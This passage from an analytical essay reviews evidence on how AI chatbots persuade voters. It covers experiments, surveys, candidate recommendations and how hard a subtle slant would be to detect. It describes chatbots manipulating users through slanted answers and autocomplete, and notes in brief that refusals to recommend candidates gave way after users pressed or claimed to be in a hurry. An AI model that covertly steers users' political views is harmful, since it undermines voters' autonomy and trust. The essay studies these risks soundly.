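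Opposing messages could also leave votes unchanged but voters confused. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor judges of accuracy. How strongly they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. Someone who hears two fluent and contradictory cases may be unable to tell which is better supported, and might stop trying to find out. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry, that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out what matters most. Nobody in their experiments heard two AI systems contradict each other, so this remains a plausible guess.

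### Conversations no campaign could hold before

Defenders of the scaling argument can object that the historical record is a poor guide to AI, because no past campaign could hold millions of tailored conversations. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes this case, though it concedes much to sceptics. It finds no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people, and it argues on evolutionary grounds that brief encounters with untrusted strangers are unlikely to change people's important actions easily. But it also says that friends and partners probably influence people much more than campaigns do, although data on this are hard to get. AI systems that people spend a lot of time with might therefore have a very large influence without being superhuman persuaders.

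This objection contains two claims, one about the number of conversations and one about their depth. The field experiments are evidence against the first. Working America's canvassers held personal conversations and could adapt to the person at the door, but in nearly all the experiments their average effect on people's choice of candidate was about zero. Holding ten million such conversations would still leave the average effect near zero.

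AI might persuade people better than canvassers do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI conversations moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did. But those conversations were about policies, with paid participants and no election campaign under way. If voters ignore canvassers because they have already heard the arguments and intend to vote for their party anyway, a more fluent speaker with more facts won't necessarily persuade them. AI persuasion at scale seems more dangerous in contests without party labels and on subjects people know little about.

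The 49 experiments don't rule out the claim about depth, because none of them resembles months of daily conversation with a system that a person trusts. We can learn little about the effects of such conversations from a single doorstep visit. For the same reason, the claim has little direct evidence in its favour.

*The Paradox of Small Effects* argues that small results can also mislead because each message is a tiny part of what a person sees in a lifetime. Suppose an experiment changes 2 per cent of someone's lifetime exposure to media and moves their opinion by 0.2 points. If every 2 per cent had the same effect, the total would be 10 points. The true total could be much smaller, because the hundredth similar message may have much less effect than the first. Even a large total doesn't help a campaign that controls only a small part of what people see.

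### What evidence would decide it

The most direct test would be a field experiment in a real election. Researchers would randomly choose which voters to invite to talk to a chatbot and then compare how everyone on the two lists voted, including those who ignored the invitation. The difficulty is size. Suppose 2 per cent of those invited take part, and a net 5 in 100 of the participants switch to the promoted candidate. The average effect on everyone invited is then 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 percentage points. A standard calculation gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect d on a closely divided vote:

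n ≈ 3.92 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.001) would take about 3.9 million people in each group. Background information about the voters could reduce that number, but a study of ordinary size would most likely report no detectable effect. Among 50 million voters, however, 0.1 points is 50,000 people, enough to decide a very close contest. Sceptics therefore can't treat every null result as proof that there was no effect.

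A cheaper design would randomize only people who had already agreed to chat, giving some a persuasive conversation and others a neutral one. About 1,600 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 5 percentage points. Researchers would have to count separately how many people accept an invitation to chat. They would also have to ask about votes close to election day, since early effects in general elections have tended to fade.

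To test whether opposing AI arguments cancel out, researchers could randomly assign people to hear an AI system argue for a proposal, against it, both or neither. If they do, people who heard both sides would hold the same views, on average, as those who heard neither. Varying the order of the conversations and the number of days between them would show whether the side heard last has an advantage, and giving one side a better model would show how much unequal access to better models matters. Participants should also answer factual questions and say how much they trust various sources, because otherwise the researchers could mistake confusion for the absence of an effect.

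Repeated contact is the hardest part to study. In experiments with short articles and video clips from partisan media, Baum and colleagues found that effects could last up to a week, but they estimated that detecting whether the effects of several exposures add up would require an unrealistic number of participants. A chatbot conversation has a larger immediate effect than a clip, so a study might need fewer people, but they would have to keep talking to the chatbot for months. Companies whose assistants people already use every day could run such a study much more easily than academics.

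## The case that influence comes through assistants people already consult

Companies that run everyday assistants have another advantage over campaigns because people come to them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours one September evening going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, without a campaign inviting him or a researcher paying him.

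The third view of mass influence starts with people who bring their own questions to a chatbot, so nobody has to win their attention first. Influence then lies with whoever trains the assistant or writes its standing instructions, because their decisions affect every conversation it has. In *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*, Wilkins quotes the researcher David Rand, who warns that AI companies could change minds if they "put a thumb on the scale". A slant can also come from the model's training data or the websites it searches, without anyone intending it.

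### What equal access leaves unequal

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if every campaign had equally good AI, power could shift to the companies that build and control the models, because they can decide which positions the models can be used to argue for.

Suppose two campaigns each hold a million conversations using the same model. The model makes the best case it can for campaign A and wins over a net 5 in every 100 people. For campaign B it adds caveats and leaves out the strongest evidence, and wins over a net 4 in every 100. A finishes 10,000 people ahead, although both campaigns paid the same price. B would notice if the model refused to argue its case, but it would need a large experiment to detect a slightly weaker argument.

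Hackenburg and colleagues discuss contests in which both sides use AI. Extending their argument to everyday assistants removes the campaigns, because the voter asks the question and the supplier's choices shape the answer. The extension also assumes that answers can change people's minds even when nobody presents them as persuasion.

Suppliers also have a lot of control over whether the answers are true. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accuracy varied widely between models, and participants were poor judges of it. The researchers therefore conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the systems. Errors can affect an election even without changing anyone's opinion. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports on tests in October 2026 in which 5.9 per cent of answers about voting procedures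 contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy in those tests depended more on the chatbot than on the question.

AI companies already set rules for how their assistants answer political questions. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, compared these rules before the midterms. OpenAI worked with Democracy Works, a provider of voting information, to answer questions about how to vote. Anthropic trained its assistant, Claude, not to volunteer political opinions, and Google said its tools should offer a range of perspectives. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test whether the rules worked. All three companies say they aim for neutrality, but they could change their rules.

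Suppliers do not fully control what their assistants say. NPR also reports that campaigns and influence operations now write material for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimization. An answer about a candidate may therefore depend on who worked hardest to get material in front of the chatbot. Suppliers can still decide which sources their assistants should rely on, but they may not notice every attempt to influence the answers.

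### How many voters ask a chatbot

In mid-October 2026, 8 per cent of American adults were using chatbots for election information, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), based on a survey of 5,273 adults. Of those using chatbots this way, 76 per cent wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, 71 per cent were checking things they had heard elsewhere, and 40 per cent wanted suggestions on how to vote. About 3 per cent of all adults (40 per cent of the 8 per cent) therefore wanted help with their choice.

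A Yale University study found a much higher number. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, about 2,500 people in 35 states with Senate races used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok in the weeks before the election, and 36 per cent of them asked for help choosing a candidate.

The Yale study does not show that a third of the electorate was asking chatbots how to vote, because the researchers recruited only people who used a chatbot at least once a week. Pew Research Center found that only about half of adults use one at all. Participants were also using the chatbots as part of a study, and some might not have raised the election otherwise.

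The share of voters who ask an assistant how to vote matters for any estimate of its influence. Suppose a slanted assistant wins over a net 1 in every 100 people who ask. In an electorate of 50 million, Pew Research Center's figures imply that 1.6 million people would ask, so the assistant would win over a net 16,000. If 36 per cent of voters asked, it would win over 180,000, about eleven times as many.

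Other surveys suggest that 8 per cent may be low. NPR cites a September survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which about one in five voters said they consulted chatbots for election news and voting. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites recent surveys that found between 10 and 15 per cent. Some of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions and whether researchers surveyed voters or all adults.

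People can also get political answers from AI summaries in search results, without choosing to consult a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (2025), 65 per cent of adults said they at least sometimes came across these summaries. That figure covers summaries on every subject, and only 6 per cent of those who had seen them trusted them a lot. Even so, anyone who could slant the summaries would reach far more people than the 8 per cent who ask a chatbot about an election.

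Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations with Claude in October and found that 0.51 per cent, or roughly 1,300, concerned elections or voting. This is a share of conversations, not of people, so it doesn't show that political use is negligible. Someone who talks to Claude a hundred times in a month might ask about the election only once, and their vote could depend on that conversation.

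### When an assistant recommends a candidate

Assistants usually decline to endorse a candidate when a user first asks, but they often endorse one later in the conversation. The Yale researchers compared requests from people who had shared their views with requests from people who had not. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) had 160 users in five states send fixed questions through their own ChatGPT accounts just before the election. A typical question named one priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. CITP repeated the test with 167 users about a week after the vote for *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026).

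| Study | What the user did | Assistant | Share with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | Asked without sharing any views | Grok | 14% |
| Yale | Asked after sharing views | ChatGPT | 79% |
| Yale | Asked after sharing views | Claude | 40% |
| CITP, before the election | Sent a fixed question naming a priority | ChatGPT | 2 of 576 answers |
| CITP, after the election | Asked whom they should have voted for | ChatGPT | 34 of 616 answers |

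Grok and Gemini fell between ChatGPT and Claude once users had shared their views. The two studies found very different results for ChatGPT, probably because the Yale participants could keep talking and explain what they wanted. Similarly, when NPR's journalists posed as New York voters, all five chatbots declined at first. After two or three prompts, in which the journalists claimed to be in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates to vote for. A test that stops at the first refusal will therefore miss much of the advice that a persistent user can get.

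An assistant can recommend a candidate without bias. If it accurately matches each user's views to the candidates' positions, it may help everyone vote the way they already wanted to. The Yale study did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased, or whether anyone followed them.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports on an audit of political bias in which the research studio Convovo ordered models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent. These figures show the direction of each model's preference but are a poor measure of its strength, because a model that slightly favours one party in every race will pick that party every time when forced to choose. Convovo used a developer interface, and the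 consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined the same request, although the studio's head, Tapan Parikh, said that simple prompts could get around this.

In a test closer to realistic use, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the preferences and priorities of 6,022 German voters from an election survey and asked which party each should choose. The recommendations appeared to favour the AfD, a far-right party, at the expense of smaller parties such as Die Linke. In Sweden, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots and found that only Grok's answers aligned equally with the positions of the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates. The paper cites a similar American test in which every model leaned towards the Democrats. AI models do not all share one political slant, and a model that leans left in one country may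 lean right in another.

### Experiments with slanted assistants

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether politically slanted answers from an AI assistant change people's opinions. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each used a version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants knew they were talking to AI but not that it might be biased.

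In the first task, people used the assistant to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most treated it as a search engine. About 81 per cent of opening questions asked what the topic was, and only about 6 per cent of participants asked for the model's opinion. Still, on topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative version moved towards support compared with those who used the neutral one. Their odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high (regression coefficient 0.98; e^0.98 ≈ 2.7). Republicans who used the liberal version moved the other way.

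On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version reduced support among both Democrats and Republicans. The liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral version also moved both groups in a liberal direction. Developers could therefore influence opinion on unfamiliar subjects with a model they believe is neutral.

In the second task, participants acted as mayors and divided a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, discussed it with the assistant, and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut that of public safety by 6.6. The assistant was openly giving advice in this task, and 48 per cent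 of participants asked what it thought.

Participants who recognized the bias were no less affected by it, while those who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less. Fisher and colleagues did not randomly assign recognition of the bias or knowledge of AI, so other differences between people could explain both results. The experiment also used much blunter instructions than a company would choose if it hoped to avoid attention.

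A biased assistant can influence people who haven't asked it anything. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about social issues while an AI system suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and people's opinions moved towards it. Most participants were unaware of the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text.

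That is 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about as much as AI moved people in the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough, because the issues and control groups differed and the figure comes from a news summary. But it suggests that a writing aid may have a large immediate effect without arguing openly.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the biased assistant had already filtered the ideas they could choose from. A person writing about the death penalty might see three sensible arguments against it and none in favour, accept the one that seems most convincing, and feel that the conclusion was entirely their own. *Reactive Writers* did not strictly test cause and effect, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

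Warnings have had mixed results. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the effect of slanted autocomplete, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that suspicion can help people resist. In that experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT, and some first read that its training data favoured sources sympathetic to the opposing party. Telling people which side an assistant supposedly favours may work better than a general warning about bias. However, the chatbot in this experiment was challenging views that most economists reject, so distrust of an assistant may also lead people to dismiss its good information.

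### Rival assistants and wary users

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy if many people used it. The experiments don't show this, because they measured opinions shortly after people had used an assistant researchers had assigned them, whereas people ordinarily choose their own assistants and also hear from friends, opponents and the news. Nobody has yet shown that a slant in a widely used assistant changed public opinion or an election result.

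Rival assistants may partly offset each other's effect on the electorate, for example if Grok pulls its users to the right and ChatGPT pulls its users to the left. They would cancel out completely only if the numbers of users and the strength of the effects balanced. People may also choose the assistant that suits their politics, and the two groups would then drift apart even if the overall vote stayed the same.

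Assistants also adapt to individual users. Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tends to mirror users' biases. CITP tested this by sending the same questions with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, and the gap between the answers Democrats and Republicans received grew by 0.19 standard deviations. The effect is small, well under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale of partisan slant. This adaptation works against a uniform push in one direction, but it could make people more confident in what they already believe.

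Users can notice a crude attempt at influence. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) describes a popular chatbot whose answers stated that its creators had instructed it to accept "white genocide" as real. Some chatbots are openly slanted, so people who dislike their views can use others. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, describe Grok as one of several chatbots explicitly intended to reflect their owners' views.

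Careful users sometimes check one chatbot's answer against another's. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR this was better than asking the same model twice, but that he had seen no evidence it worked. Comparing assistants can reveal a slant only if they don't share it. In the Swedish study, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral took fairly similar positions, so a voter who consulted all four might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

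### Why a small tilt would be hard to detect

A company that wanted to influence an election would have good reason to be subtle. It could make an assistant mention one party's strengths slightly more often, or search for one candidate's record more thoroughly than the other's. No single answer would look suspicious, so researchers would have to collect a great many to find the pattern. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 1,600 independent answers in each of the two sets being compared. For a difference of 0.02, they would need about 39,000 in each. Collecting that many is feasible, as Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, describes a far larger project around the 2024 US election.

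Finding a baseline to compare the answers with is harder. The company can run its model with and without a particular instruction, but outsiders see only the finished product and may not agree on what a neutral answer would be. If an assistant describes one candidate less favourably, that candidate may have a worse record. Comparing answers over time does not solve this, because the MIT researchers found that the traits models associated with candidates shifted anyway, so a deliberate change could look like ordinary drift.

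Products also change quickly. Before the midterms, 78 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to CITP's questions about how to vote cited Democracy Works. When CITP repeated the test about a week after the election, none did. The change may have been sensible once voting was over, but it shows how soon an audit can go out of date. Many audits also use developer interfaces, which lack the memory and some of the instructions that shape what ordinary users see.

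A tilt too small to notice would probably move few votes at the level of use that Pew Research Center recorded. If it won over a net 1 in every 1,000 of the 1.6 million people asking for advice in the earlier example, the favored side would gain 1,600 supporters in an electorate of 50 million. If half the electorate asked, it would gain 25,000. Local contests may be more exposed even now, because margins can be a few hundred votes and there is less news coverage to contradict a chatbot. Several of the voters NPR interviewed relied on chatbots for local races.

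## How far one AI conversation moves opinions

A chatbot's influence depends on how much each conversation changes people's minds. In experiments, chatbots have ranged from no more persuasive than humans to clearly more persuasive than champion debaters. Newer models probably explain some of the difference, but the studies also compared different things.

### Early debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the earlier tests of AI persuasion in live conversation. Starting in December 2023, the researchers recruited 900 Americans to debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after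 a ten-minute debate. In half of the debates, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had this personal data. The odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent were then 81.2 per cent higher than in debates between two people without such data. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this does not mean that GPT-4 changed 81 per cent more minds. When GPT-4 and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64 per cent of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported 81.7 per cent with 820 participants. The two figures come from largely the same debates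 and should not count as separate evidence.

A simpler analysis, which Salvi and colleagues consider less suitable for their data, puts the average advantage at 0.36 on the five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment shows how GPT-4 compared with a human opponent, but it is weaker evidence of how far GPT-4 moved people from where they started. In every condition except the one with personalized GPT-4, participants tended to finish closer to the side they had argued for. Making a case may strengthen a person's belief in it, and the experiment had no comparison group that chatted about something neutral.

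GPT-4 did this under instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and people wrote more. About three-quarters of the participants who debated it correctly guessed that it was AI.

### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of persuasion by 21.9 per cent compared with a human opponent, a result that could easily be due to chance. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the original article's claim that personal data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. They had miscalculated the p-value for the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without the data, which was 0.07, not 0.04, and so missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

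The data may still have helped. The corrected estimate is a 48.7 per cent increase in the odds (95 per cent confidence interval −2.9 to 127.6 per cent). With so few debates in each condition, the results fit both a very large benefit and none at all.

Other experiments suggest that tailoring adds little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, told some chatbots to ignore participants' concerns and background in conversations about Poland's 2025 presidential election. The persuasive effect fell from 9.9 to 8.4 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

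If generic arguments work almost as well as tailored ones, a campaign doesn't need a detailed file on every voter, which would make AI persuasion easier to scale. But propaganda tailored to each recipient, one of the most feared uses of AI, would then be less of an advance on ordinary propaganda.

### Shifting voters between candidates

Lin and colleagues ran their largest experiment before the 2024 US presidential election. The 2,306 participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strong support for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strong support for Donald Trump). They then chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, explained why, and exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured one of the candidates and could search the internet. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the conversation lasted roughly six minutes.

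In an experiment with chatbots that argued for Harris or Trump, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved 2.3 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

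For their main estimates in these three experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the other's. There was no control group that had a neutral conversation. Across supporters of both sides, the two groups finished 2.9 points apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved its average participant by about half that gap. Most of the movement came from people who initially favored the other candidate, because a chatbot that argued for someone's preferred candidate strengthened that preference only slightly.

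The US effect may have been smaller because voters already knew so much about the candidates and had strong party loyalties. Kalla and Broockman give the same explanation for why campaign contact fails in general elections. A fourth experiment by Lin and colleagues fits this explanation. It tested opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic substances, where voters can rely less on party labels. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who talked to a chatbot in favour finished 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one against. Strong opponents who talked to the chatbot in favour finished 14.8 points more supportive than strong opponents in a control group. The experiment had only about 500 participants, so these estimates are imprecise, but they are far larger than those for the presidential race.

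The chatbots relied on facts and evidence, some of which was inaccurate. When Lin and colleagues told them to avoid facts, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

Myers and Rosenbluth report that a short AI conversation was roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent US presidential elections. But Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements among people who were paying attention. The fourfold figure comes from comparing a new experiment with older results for advertising, so differences in participants, questions or elections could explain part of the gap.

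Participants' beliefs about the chatbot also matter. Lin and colleagues report that in the US experiment they told participants beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, instead describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. People who expect neutral information may be less sceptical, so the US result may be a better guide to the influence of a secretly slanted assistant than to that of a chatbot that openly campaigns for a candidate.

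### What "1 in 25" and "1 in 10" mean

News reports often described the results as changed votes. David Rand, a senior author, told the news agency AFP that about one in 25 respondents in the US and about one in 10 in Canada and Poland switched, the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reported. Myers and Rosenbluth explain that these people had not supported the chatbot's candidate before but did afterward.

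The figures come from a separate question about how people would vote if the election were held that day, so they are not conversions of the 3.9 and 10 points. The US numbers are close, since one in 25 is 4 per cent, but they need not be, because the number of people who change sides depends on people's initial views.

In the US experiment, some switchers had first said they would vote for a third party or not vote at all. Winning over one of them changes the margin by one vote, instead of the two gained by winning over a supporter of the rival candidate.

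A count of switchers is also not a net figure, because it leaves out existing supporters whom the conversation put off. Changes in the overall share of supporters take them into account, and in the US experiment they were smaller than one in 25:

| Chatbot's candidate | Rise in support from before to after the conversation | Lead over the group that talked to the rival's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 2.1 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
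| Trump | 1.4 percentage points | 2.2 percentage points |

The last column combines the effects of two opposing chatbots. The middle column is the better guide to what a campaign's own chatbot would achieve, and it suggests a gain of about one or two supporters per 100 conversations. That estimate may be slightly off because there was no neutral control group. In Canada and Poland, the differences between people who talked to opposing chatbots were much larger, between 6 and 10 percentage points when the chatbots could use facts and tailor their arguments.

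Some of the gain may have come from motivating existing supporters to vote rather than from changing minds. Participants whose chatbot argued for the candidate they already supported rated their likelihood of voting higher afterwards, by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters. Rand acknowledged that intending to vote is not the same as voting.

### AI against practised human persuaders

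Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had strong reasons to try. The human and AI persuaders argued for the same ten UK policy positions, and participants did not know which kind they were talking to. The AI persuaders used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which were instructed to persuade by providing information.

The researchers first recruited 132 laypeople through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. To find talented amateurs, they also held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed in 9,475 conversations over three weeks, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice, averaged about eight hours of paid research, and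 chose the policy positions they thought they could argue best. The top performers among the tournament winners and the debaters won prizes of up to £1,000, and they earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues later recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations, and they received the issues a week in advance.

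| Human persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Unlike the candidate experiments, these used a neutral chat as the control, so the effects measure how far a persuader moved the average participant. Adding AI's lead to the human effect gives about 13 points for AI in every row. That is more than twice the roughly 5 points that each chatbot probably achieved, on average, in Canada and Poland. Much of the difference could come from the subject, since people may be more attached to a preferred candidate than to a view on a policy. These conversations were also about twice as long.

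More skilled people were more persuasive. The tournament winners moved opinions about 50% further than random laypeople did, and nearly as far as the debaters did. But none of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had practised against the AI and studied its replies.

AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement. The average lead may therefore understate what AI adds for a campaign trying to win over opponents.

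Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. The gap of 16.5 percentage points between AI and human persuaders is a safer measure of AI's advantage, because the 48 per cent is not a net share.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked the human persuaders about their approach. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or attentive questions than on facts. AI still led by 6.0 points when compared with those conversations, which were no more persuasive than the human conversations that relied on information. Using too many facts and too little warmth therefore seems unlikely to explain why the human persuaders did worse.

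Typed chat favours AI, however. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over coached debaters disappeared. The software also prevented people from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser on a doorstep can use their face and voice, and doesn't have to type. The experiments show that AI beats these experts in text, which is where campaigns would use it at scale, but they don't show that it would beat them in person.

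### Why older studies found no advantage

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is approximately

g = (average for AI − average for humans) ÷ standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary, makes it possible to combine studies that used different scales. The pooled result was g = 0.02, with a p-value of 0.53. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, this would be an advantage of half a point. AI's lead of 4.6 points over elite debaters would be a g of about 0.18.

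A value near zero means that AI and people were about equally persuasive, whether both changed many minds or neither changed any.

The age of the studies is an obvious reason for the discrepancy. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, before Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments. Five of the 12 results that Hölbling's team combined came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are several generations older than the models that beat the debaters.

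Seven of the 12 results came from single written messages instead of conversations. A person writing one message of fixed length can take an hour and include as many facts as an AI does, so the AI's speed gives it no advantage. In a live conversation, AI can answer each objection immediately and at length. Two of the results measured how effective a message seemed, not whether it changed anyone's opinion.

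Results also depend on the human competitor. Almost half of the participants came from Chen and colleagues' experiments, which used a fairly recent model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in conversation. They found that chatbots roughly matched campaign advertisements. This is consistent with chatbots beating debaters, because professionals have time to test and polish an advertisement, while a debater has to improvise.

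These explanations are plausible, but the meta-analysis can't confirm them. About 76 per cent of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues tested the AI model, the type of exchange and the subject separately, and none had a statistically significant effect. Together, the three accounted for 82 per cent of the differences between studies, but a statistical model with several factors can fit 12 results well by accident. Argyle and colleagues also found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so conversation alone may not make AI more persuasive. It may help mainly when the AI uses it to supply more information.

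### What paid conversations cannot show

Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people they were trying to persuade about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a median conversation of 14 minutes. Participants could leave after their second message, but the pay gave them a reason to stay. The researchers also excluded people who failed a check on whether they were engaging properly. That makes sense in a study of how arguments work, but a campaign can't exclude inattentive voters.

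The participants had also chosen to join online studies, and many took part several times. Repetition does not seem to explain AI's lead, since it was also present in people's first sessions. The lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. But no subgroup consisted of people who would refuse to talk to a political chatbot, so the data don't show whether such people would be easier or harder to persuade.

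Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A neutral control chat does not solve this problem, because people who have just read several long messages in favour of a policy can guess the purpose of the study. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness does not easily explain why a small part of the effect remained months later. This is a good argument that some of the change was real, but it does not show that all 13 points were.

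The experiments also don't show how persuasive a shorter conversation would be. Nobody randomly assigned participants to talk for two minutes or 14, and comparing those who left early with those who stayed would be misleading, since people may leave because the argument isn't persuading them. A two-minute exchange might have most of the effect if people are persuaded mainly by the first few facts, or very little if persuasion depends on answering their objections.

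## Whether better models keep getting more persuasive

The evidence so far suggests that AI models are not becoming much more persuasive with each generation. Making a model larger makes it only a little more persuasive, though changing how developers train it or how users instruct it can have a larger effect. The rate of improvement matters because experiments on AI persuasion take months to run and publish. If each new generation moved opinions much further than the last, results from 2025 would soon understate what a campaign could achieve.

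### What a larger model adds to a single message

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's size affects its persuasiveness. Size here means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The researchers had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten US policy issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and the researchers assumed 300 billion for the largest, whose makers do not publish the figure. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their opinions on an issue after reading either one message of 150 to 250 words or, in the control group, no message.

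The fitted relation between size and persuasive effect, in points, is roughly

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N ÷ 37.9 billion)

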